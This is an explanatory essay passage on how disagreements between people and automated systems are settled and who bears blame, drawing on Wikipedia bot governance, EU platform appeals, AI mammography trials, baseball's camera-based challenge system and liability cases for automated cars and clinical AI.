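An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be a judge in his own cause, yet most of the answers so far allow it. A human who always has the last word decides whether her own decision should stand, and a robot that takes over in an emergency decides that its own reading of the danger is good enough. In the off-switch model, the robot most likely to bypass the human was one that was wrongly certain, and people who are wrongly certain behave in much the same way. An arbiter can also be mistaken, but he has not already committed to one of the answers.

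A review can also undo a decision that neither party would have withdrawn, and a ruling can improve the rule for later cases. After the Überlingen collision, pilots and controllers got a clear rule about which instruction to follow. A deferral rule improves only when someone finds out which answer was right. People can also challenge a decision because they object to its aim, an objection that no accuracy record would show.

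In the imaginary clinic, the doctor reads 85% of scans correctly and the software reads 90% correctly. Their errors are independent, and they disagree about 22 scans in 100. A second doctor, also right 85% of the time, could act as arbiter and read only those 22.

| Who settles the 22 disagreements | Settled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The first doctor | 8.5 | 85% |
| The software | 13.5 | 90% |
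| A second doctor who errs independently of both | 18.7 | 95.2% |
| A second doctor who half the time simply sides with the first | 13.6 | 90.1% |

An independent arbiter removes about half of the software's errors and adds 22 readings. If the arbiter tends to side with her colleague, the clinic pays for just as many readings but gets almost no improvement over the software alone.

### How Wikipedia governs its bots

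Wikipedia has run a procedure of this kind for two decades. Its bots are programs that edit pages from their own accounts. Unlike an advisory system, they carry out their decisions, but they act only on web pages, so they are not robots in the sense used here.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how the English-language Wikipedia approves and oversees bots. The Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of bot developers and other editors, must approve each bot for one well-defined task before it starts. Any editor can raise an objection with the bot's operator, who must answer it or risk losing the approval. Any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. The most controversial cases can go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors. Wikipedia's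 current bot policy still requires approval for a specific task and an operator who answers complaints, and it still lets administrators block the bot.

Human editors can also undo a bot's work themselves, because Wikipedia saves every earlier version of a page. This matters most for ClueBot NG, which finds and removes vandalism within seconds, without anyone's approval. According to its Wikipedia page, its operators set its threshold by choosing the largest share of good edits they will let it remove. At the present limit of 0.1%, it catches about 40% of vandalism, down from about 55% at the earlier limit of 0.25%.

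Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the old limit the bot would remove 2,750 of them, along with up to 238 good edits. At the new limit it would remove 2,000, along with up to 95 good edits. The change lets through about five more acts of vandalism for each good edit it spares, which is sensible where human editors can deal with what the bot misses. The 0.1% limit is still less strict than it sounds, because it is a share of all good edits, not of the bot's removals. Up to 95 of the 2,095 removals, or about one in 22, would be wrong.

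The bot normally does not remove the same person's edit to the same page twice in one day, so a user who restores her edit prevails, at least until a human editor objects. She can also report the error, but she has to know that these options exist. Geiger and Halfaker cite research showing that some newcomers cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person or a bot, and they note concern about what happens when a bot removes someone's first contribution. A newcomer may leave without appealing, in which case records of appeals will not include her.

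### The bot that signed people's comments

Approval in advance did not prevent a dispute over HagermanBot, which R. Stuart Geiger recounts in a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011). Wikipedia's guidelines ask people to sign their comments on discussion pages, and many forget. Editors used to add the missing names by hand occasionally, but in late 2006 a user called Hagerman wrote a bot to do it every time. One member of the approvals group, who ran a bot himself, asked two questions and approved it about a day later, and nobody else took part in the discussion.

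The bot signed 790 comments on its first day. Some users were embarrassed to have their lapses corrected immediately. One, Sensemaker, typed his name by hand instead of using the standard code, so the bot kept adding a second signature, which he kept removing. He asked Hagerman to exempt him. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes, but changed his mind after another editor argued that discussions need the date and time that the standard code adds.

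Sensemaker then took his complaint to the approvals group. Hagerman's supporters pointed out that the bot had approval and was only enforcing an accepted guideline. Its critics replied that they had accepted a guideline that people applied occasionally, and that having a machine apply it to everyone without exception was different. Rich Farmbrough, an editor, thought Hagerman had read the guideline correctly but suggested letting people opt out anyway, because bots should be better behaved than people. Hagerman agreed the next day.

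The opt-out ended most of the arguments without anyone ruling on whether signatures should be compulsory. It worked because the stakes were low and one user's exemption hardly affected anyone else, although readers of Sensemaker's comments did lose the time stamp. People who objected still had to opt out themselves, which is why some critics had wanted the bot to sign only for those who asked.

Farmbrough soon extended the idea with a tag that anyone can place on a page to keep cooperating bots away. The approvals group later required bots that deliver newsletters to let recipients opt out. Wikipedia's policy still does not require every bot to obey the tag, and for some bots such a rule would make no sense. If ClueBot NG had to obey it, for example, a vandal could add the tag to protect his edits.

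The story also shows a weakness of advance approval. The committee could check whether the bot worked, but the people it would annoy did not yet know about it, so they could object only later, through challenges.

### Do Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

The 2017 paper *Even Good Bots Fight*, which was widely reported in the news, claimed that Wikipedia's bots undo each other's edits on a large scale, partly because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. If this were true, it would be a serious objection to governing machines through committees and complaints.

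Geiger and Halfaker looked at what the bots were doing and found that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot reversed 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Those bots had been maintaining links between different language versions of the same article. Wikipedia had since moved the links to a central database, and Addbot was removing the old ones with approval. The earlier paper's data ended in 2010, but its method would have counted Addbot's reversals as conflict.

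In another case, two bots running the same code seemed to disagree about where a link on Japan and the United States should lead because human editors had renamed the article and then changed the name back. Each time, a bot updated the link to match.

Genuine conflicts do occur. A bot called Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and another called FrescoBot shortened them. They reversed each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone noticed and Mathbot's developer fixed it. The bots did no real damage, which may be why the fix took so long, since a procedure that relies on complaints works slowly when nobody is harmed enough to complain.

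The two bots' developers did not disagree about those links. But Mathbot's developer argued with the people behind some other bots, which corrected a kind of link that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage. Mathbot kept restoring those links, and its developer insisted that they made a useful index for editors of mathematics articles. Geiger and Halfaker distinguish disputes like this one, in which people disagree about what a machine should do, from conflicts between the machines.

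*Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) analysed more than 250 opinions from the early years of Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which hears disputes that editors cannot resolve themselves. The paper found that the committee ruled on how users had behaved and left the content of their dispute alone. In one case, editors fought over whether Charles Darwin's biography should mention that Abraham Lincoln was born on the same day. The committee banned two of them for a month and left the others free to continue the dispute.

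An arbiter who judges only conduct can keep order in a dispute about Darwin without being an expert on him. A committee could use the same method to discipline a bot's operator for ignoring complaints, without deciding whether the bot's edits were correct. The method would not help a patient who needs to know whether she has a tumour, because that requires deciding which diagnosis is correct.

### Appeals against automated removals

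Large online platforms remove far more material than any committee could review in advance, so their users have to rely on appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires a platform that removes a user's post to give her reasons and tell her whether it used automation. Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and so does someone who reported a post that the platform decided to leave up. The platform may not decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

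That wording allows a great deal of automation. The reviewer works for the company that removed the post, and if she sees the software's verdict before looking at the post and has a long queue, she may well accept the verdict out of automation bias.

Article 21 therefore adds outside bodies that national regulators certify as independent of both platforms and users. The user chooses one, which should normally decide within 90 days, or within 180 if the dispute is very complex. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's fee. The platform must take part in good faith, but the ruling is not binding.

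Independence is a matter of degree here too. The law forbids paying a body's reviewers according to the outcome, but users choose which body hears their case, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases.

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The Commission also reports that outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. This figure includes default decisions, which the centre made in the user's favour because the platform had not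 supplied the disputed content. Platforms can fairly be criticized for not cooperating in those cases, but the default decisions are not evidence that the content was wrongly removed.

Even without defaults, it would be a mistake to conclude that platforms are wrong about half the time. People choose which decisions to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal bad ones. These invented figures assume that reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

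| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 50,000 (5%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 4,750 | 990 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 50% |

Platform A makes five times as many errors as platform B, but their reversal rates are almost the same. On both platforms, 90% of users with a good case never appeal. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by making appeals so easy that people file hopeless ones, or by telling reviewers to uphold more decisions. As with a deferral rule, only a random sample of all decisions would show the real error rate. The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. These are better evidence than the appeals if platforms measure accuracy honestly.

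### A third reading in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Hospitals can therefore replace one reader with software and keep their existing procedure for disagreements.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues tested this at a Stockholm hospital in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting, which made the final decision. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the meeting and found:

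| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists. The result for AI alone is less radical than it looks, because radiologists still decided which flagged women to recall.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), found that the meeting recalled about 5% of women whose scans only the AI had flagged, and about 14% of those whose scans only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on a single radiologist's. Multiplying these rates gives roughly ten cancers detected for every 1,000 scans that only the AI flagged, and five for every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged.

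So the meeting dismissed the AI's flags more readily, although they led to more cancers being found. It may have been right in most cases, since a low recall rate and a high yield can mean that it skilfully picked out the few good flags. But the figures are also consistent with radiologists trusting a colleague's suspicion more than a program's. The radiologists at the meeting had no personal stake in the disagreement, but they belonged to the same profession as one side, which may be enough to tilt a close decision.

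Germany tried a procedure in which software could trigger a second look by a radiologist. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed more than 460,000 women. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 3,959 alerts, and doctors found 204 cancers among those women. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use it, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

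Here the radiologist reviewed challenges to her own decisions, and she rejected almost three alerts out of four. Most of the rejected alerts were probably false alarms. The 204 cancers show that a challenge is worth having even when the original decision-maker reviews it, but they don't show how many more cancers an independent reader would have found among the 2,882 rejected alerts.

Researchers can look for such missed cancers by following women whom nobody recalled. Sweden's MASAI trial did this with nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned either to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. In results that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in 2026, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result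 is good evidence that the AI group did no worse. Platform appeals don't provide this kind of evidence because they don't cover people who had no reason to complain.

### Ball or strike

In the 2026 season, Major League Baseball made a machine the arbiter of human decisions. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind him calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. Players may now challenge that call, and a camera system then decides. The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), gives the rules:

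- Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge, by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds and without help from anyone else.
- Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning.
- If the cameras failed to track the pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge.

In trials in spring 2025 a review took 13.8 seconds on average, and the cameras failed to track 4 of 88,534 pitches.

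Players made 10,557 challenges over the full season, or 4.35 per game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The system overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls, or 54%. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49% and pitchers 40%.

These figures are a real example of the problem with reversal rates. In April, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, with the same 54% success rate. The system had therefore overturned about 1.4% of all calls. The umpires' true error rate must have been higher, since players let some bad calls go, but it was far below 54%.

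The limit of two makes players selective. Suppose a team would gain G from a reversal, values the challenge it might lose at C, and thinks the umpire was wrong with probability p. It should challenge when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

p > C / (G + C)

A 25% chance of being right is enough to justify a challenge if the call matters three times as much as the challenge, but the player should be at least 75% sure if the challenge matters three times as much as the call. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players the same advice, telling them that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

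Players seem to behave roughly this way. In the first three innings, when an unused challenge is still valuable, they won 61% of their challenges. In the ninth, when there may be nothing left to save it for, they won 40%. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) shows the same pattern within a turn at bat, in figures up to June. Players won 59% of challenges on the first pitch and 38% when the next call could end the turn either way. Players were more willing to gamble in these later situations, so the lower success rates don't necessarily mean that umpires had become more accurate.

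The camera system judges each pitch without regard to the umpire's call. In baseball's older video reviews, which cover questions such as whether a runner was safe, the original call stands unless there is clear evidence against it. KSL reports that 28% of the calls teams challenged on video this season stood for lack of such evidence, without reviewers confirming that they were right. An arbiter who defers in this way favors whoever decided first. If a machine makes the first decision and a human reviewer needs clear evidence to change it, the machine's decision will stand in most doubtful cases.

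The cameras measure where the ball went, but they apply a definition of a strike that people chose and have since changed. The rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional box. The league tried this, but some slow curveballs clipped the edge of the box and counted as strikes although nobody watching would have agreed. It now uses a flat zone above the middle of the plate. The measurements are imperfect too. Philadelphia's catcher, J.T. Realmuto, says umpires hate losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch. They have some reason to, because the league puts the system's typical error at more than that.

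The league tried letting cameras call every pitch in the minor leagues but decided against it, even though accuracy alone would favour it. According to the guide, players, managers and fans there preferred challenges because they wanted to keep a human element, including the catcher's skill at making a doubtful pitch look like a strike, and full automation also led to more walks and longer games. Its survey results are more mixed, since 69% of fans at the 2025 spring trials favoured full automation over continuing with human umpires. A sport can reasonably accept some wrong calls to preserve how the game feels, but nobody would accept missed tumours for a similar reason.

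### From web pages and ballparks to robots

A third party can help settle a disagreement with a robot only if the situation stays tolerable until the ruling comes. That is often true when a delivery robot is at a blocked door or a care robot's patient has refused a vitamin, but hardly ever when a car is about to hit something. Baseball can wait 14 seconds for a ruling because play stops, but the driver changing lanes has perhaps two or three seconds, and her car keeps moving.

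Some robots already consult people elsewhere. Waymo's staff answer questions from its driverless taxis when the software is unsure what to do, though the car still does the driving. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the taxis encountered thousands of dead traffic lights. The company said the cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion. Platforms also receive many requests at once, but a post awaiting review does not hold up traffic. Requests from robots also tend to arrive together, because one event confuses many machines of the same kind.

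The ability to reverse a decision carries over to robots even less well. An editor can restore a page, but nobody can undo an injection or a collision. People can easily reverse some of a robot's physical decisions, such as where to put a box, and for those it makes sense to let the robot act first and have people review complaints afterwards. For the rest, review has to come before the action, because a later review can protect only the next person. Platforms' decisions are somewhere in between, since a removed post can be restored, but a post about yesterday's election may be worthless by then.

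Independence is hard to arrange. A remote operator employed by the robot's maker has a reason to prefer answers that keep the fleet moving. Even a fair operator usually sees the scene through the robot's own cameras, so if a faulty sensor caused the disagreement, the same fault will mislead the operator. The controller at Überlingen was independent of both crews, but he did not know what TCAS advisories they had received, and his instruction made things worse. An arbiter needs information that does not all come from one side. In a dispute between a passenger and her taxi, that might mean hearing from the passenger as well as watching the video.

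When there is no time to consult a third party during an event, people can still do so before or after it. A regulator that tests an emergency brake before allowing it on the road does roughly what Wikipedia's approvals group does, and finds it just as hard to foresee who will object. Accident investigators review the event afterwards as an appeal court would, and although they cannot change the result, they can change the rule. They need far fewer cases to change a rule than a deferral rule requires. A single collision was enough to show that the instructions on TCAS contradicted each other.

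Every system here that gives a right to challenge has also had to settle whether the human's or the machine's decision applies until an arbiter decides. ClueBot NG's removal stands until someone restores the edit, and the umpire's call stands if the cameras fail. In a moving car, there may be no time for an arbiter to decide before the car has to act.

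## Who answers for the result when one side overrides the other

If a car has to act before anyone can settle a disagreement, and it injures people by acting wrongly, they may want to know who deserves blame or who is liable, meaning who must by law pay compensation or face punishment. These can be different people. In Germany, for example, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if she did nothing wrong.

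### Does responsibility require final authority?

Billings wanted pilots to be in command partly because they bear ultimate responsibility for safety. Kempt and colleagues similarly argue that a doctor should be able to overrule diagnostic software. If two doctors disagree and one decides, others can hold that doctor responsible. Software is indifferent to the outcome and cannot take responsibility for a mistake, so Kempt and colleagues conclude that it should not have the last word and that the doctor has a "prerogative to be wrong".

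People should answer only for results they had the power to change, and whoever makes a decision should answer for it. Both principles are reasonable, and they support giving final authority to the person on the spot, but neither requires it. When a car brakes by itself, its manufacturer can answer for the braking, because it chose the threshold, had time to test it and can usually afford to pay. The principles do rule out an arrangement in which the machine decides and the human next to it takes the blame.

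There is also reason not to give someone authority that she cannot really use. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software warned that a patient might have sepsis. From experience, she believed the warning was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be mistaken, so she followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood against her own judgment.

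*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2020 and 2021 with 11 Dutch heart specialists and 20 patients about software meant to rule out heart disease. Ten of the specialists and 11 of the patients thought the doctor should remain fully responsible for the decision. Some specialists doubted this was fair when the software was neither fully transparent nor perfectly accurate. One thought a doctor would no longer be responsible if strict rules dictated what to do above or below a certain score.

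### Blame and liability in four cases

The law differs between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

| What happened | Whom people tend to blame | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The human overrode the machine and was wrong | The human, often more than if there had been no machine | The human if she was careless, and often her employer |
| The human followed the machine and was wrong | The human, but usually less | The human if a careful person would have noticed the error, and the maker if the machine was defective |
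| The machine took over and was wrong | The maker, and sometimes a human who failed to correct it | The maker if the machine was defective, though a car's keeper or insurer may have to pay first |
| The machine yielded and the human was wrong | Mainly the human | The human, and also the maker if the design encouraged the error |

If a careful doctor relies on a sound program and both are wrong, the patient may have no claim against either the doctor or the program's maker. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (2025) explains that a radiologist is liable only if she was at fault and her fault caused the harm, while liability for defective equipment does not depend on fault. A new EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. But a program that is right about 90% of scans is not necessarily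 defective just because it misread one.

After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automated MCAS system wrongly took over, some American politicians blamed the pilots' training. But in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight.

A company can be held partly at fault for a crash even when the driver overrode its system. In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a driver but does not replace him, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and the car went through a junction and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered the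 company to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

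*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, discusses Elish's example of Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, killing all 228 people on board. Elish argues that the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognized, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that people could likewise blame a nurse whose job is to check a chatbot's advice if she doesn't catch it recommending the wrong medicine.

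Responsibility was harder to assign after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

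The operator was supposed to watch the road and did not, so she deserved part of the blame. But she may have received too much of it, because Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that almost always drove well. People's attention lapses in such jobs, and Uber had no effective safeguard for when hers did.

### The burden of proof on a doctor who disagrees

Kempt and colleagues worry that, even before anyone makes a mistake, a doctor who disagrees with her hospital's diagnostic software may feel she has to prove it wrong. They call this competing authority "shadow expertise", because the software puts pressure on her judgment but cannot be held responsible for its diagnoses.

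Kempt and colleagues expect doctors to respond in two harmful ways. Some may become reluctant to suggest rare diseases, because the software will usually suggest a common one and a doctor's mistake will look worse if it contradicted the software. Others may wait for the software's answer and adopt it, so that no disagreement appears in the records. They also criticize programs that offer an answer only when they are more likely to be right than the particular doctor. That is close to a deferral rule, and a doctor who knows the program works this way will find it even harder to contradict.

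Kempt and colleagues' proposal covers meaningful disagreements, in which the doctor can understand the software's result. It requires her to consider that result as she would a colleague's second opinion and to give reasons if she rejects it. She still makes the decision, even if she can't prove the software wrong. They base her duty to give reasons on her moral responsibility for the patient, not on a presumption that the software is more likely to be right.

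Kempt and colleagues also separate responsibility from blame. If a doctor uses sound software properly and both reach the same wrong diagnosis, she is still responsible for it, but she deserves less blame than a doctor who never consulted the software. This is sensible, but it rewards agreement. A doctor gets some protection from blame for a mistake only if the software made it too, which creates the pressure to agree that Kempt and colleagues want to remove.

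### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments suggest that this pressure is real. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had also read the scan and what it had found:

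| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for the same mistake, missing bleeding, when she had disagreed with an AI system that was right. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. Jurors who learned that the system sometimes misses bleeding had more sympathy for the radiologist.

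These jurors all knew the patient had been bleeding. In the Stockholm breast-screening trial, only about ten of every 1,000 scans that the AI alone flagged led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who dismisses such a flag is usually right, and no one sues her for it. Juries see only the rare cases in which she was wrong, and may conclude that she should have trusted the AI.

A radiologist's workflow also affects whether jurors side with the patient. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 people, in which the AI had correctly flagged the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 when she had also read it beforehand without AI. The experiment cannot show whether jurors valued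 the extra reading or the fact that it was done without AI, because the radiologist who read the scan without AI also read it twice.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such findings give radiologists reasons not to disagree with AI. A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can protect herself by ordering another test, but this causes the patient discomfort and worry and raises health costs for everyone.

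An experiment on treatment found a smaller effect. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated and extended an American study that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had conducted with 2,000 people. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor chose a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, with or against the advice of the hospital's AI. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The new study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The average ratings were:

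| What the doctor did | 1,202 American lay people | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.1 as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

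Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from following AI, even when it recommends something unusual. But the first two rows also support Kempt and colleagues. Both lay groups judged the standard dose significantly less reasonable when the AI had advised against it, although the doctor had followed the textbook. The difference was half a point or less, and among the German doctors it could have been due to chance. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

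### When people blame the driver, the car or the AI

Experiments on shared driving come closest to testing the four cases. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which one party was driving and the other could override it. Each party could be a human or a machine. If the driving party was right and the other wrongly overrode it, people mainly blamed the one that intervened, whether it was the human or the machine. If the driving party made a mistake and the other failed to step in, people blamed the machine less than the human, even though both had erred.

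That second result fits Elish's idea, and so does *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022) by Niek Beckers and colleagues. Participants in that study mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder for her to avoid.

However, people don't always blame the nearest human. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. In another study it cites, people assigned more responsibility to manufacturers and the government when a self-driving car crashed than when a human driver did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants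 rated an AI system better able than its user to foresee a harmful outcome, with average scores of 68 and 38. People seem most likely to blame the nearest human when she was supposed to supervise the machine and could in theory have stopped it.

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so any blame that jurors would put on it has to go to someone else. To study where it goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants first divided it among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that provided it and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share. The participants then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again.

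Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. That range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but even a small shift can matter. If a victim has lost $100,000 and jurors find her 1% at fault, most American states would reduce her compensation by at most $1,000. A few still follow an older rule under which she would generally get nothing.

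### Laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

Several American states have passed laws on which decisions a clinician must make. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do that. Since September 2025, Texas has banned insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, and an Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to make therapeutic decisions in mental health care or to conduct therapy.

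The insurance laws limit software's role in denying care but still let it help approve care quickly. This makes sense because a wrong denial can harm a patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

A law that gives a clinician the decision cannot ensure that she makes it herself. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If doctors did work that fast, they had final authority over every claim but too little time to review it. Arizona's requirement of individual review addresses this problem more directly than a rule about who must sign the denial.

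Less protection exists for clinicians who override software. A Georgia bill introduced in 2024 would have required an AI system's health care decisions to be reviewed by someone with the authority to override them, but it did not pass. That authority would not have been enough for the nurse with the sepsis alert. She already had a way to override the alert, but she had no protection from punishment if she did so reasonably and turned out to be wrong.

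Makers and hospitals could also divide responsibility by contract. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes "Robo-Terms" for surgical robots, modelled on the standard trade terms that determine which party bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. Such terms could prevent disputes between a hospital and a manufacturer, but the patient does not sign their contract, so it should not limit whom she can sue. For certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law described by Nguyen and colleagues divides responsibility between the developers and users of automated decision systems according to each party's share of the fault.

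### Liability when a car drives itself

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, criminal responsibility depends on who or what is controlling the car. While an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company responsible for the system will have to answer for it. If the system signals the person to take over, the immunity lasts through a transition period and then ends. The person also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

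The Act removes the worst case of a person being blamed for a machine's actions, because nobody will be prosecuted for what a car did while they were entitled to look away. But if the transition period for taking back control is too short, a person who has been reading will become responsible for traffic they have not yet understood.

Under a British law of 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an automated car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a fault in the software first. German law achieves a similar result by holding the car's keeper liable. German law also lets drivers turn their attention from the road while the system drives, but they must take over if the system asks them to or circumstances make it obvious that they should.

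Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Does liability make people override too much or too little?

One patient whom Drogt and colleagues interviewed wanted doctors to carry the final responsibility because it would keep them alert. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, put a version of this idea to the test. They gave 96 Chinese doctors ten written cases. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw one from the language model GPT-5.2 and could then change their own. Each of the four groups received a different message about responsibility:

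| What the doctors were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59% |
| They were fully responsible | 60% |
| They and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally | 50% |
| A reminder of responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed | 72% |

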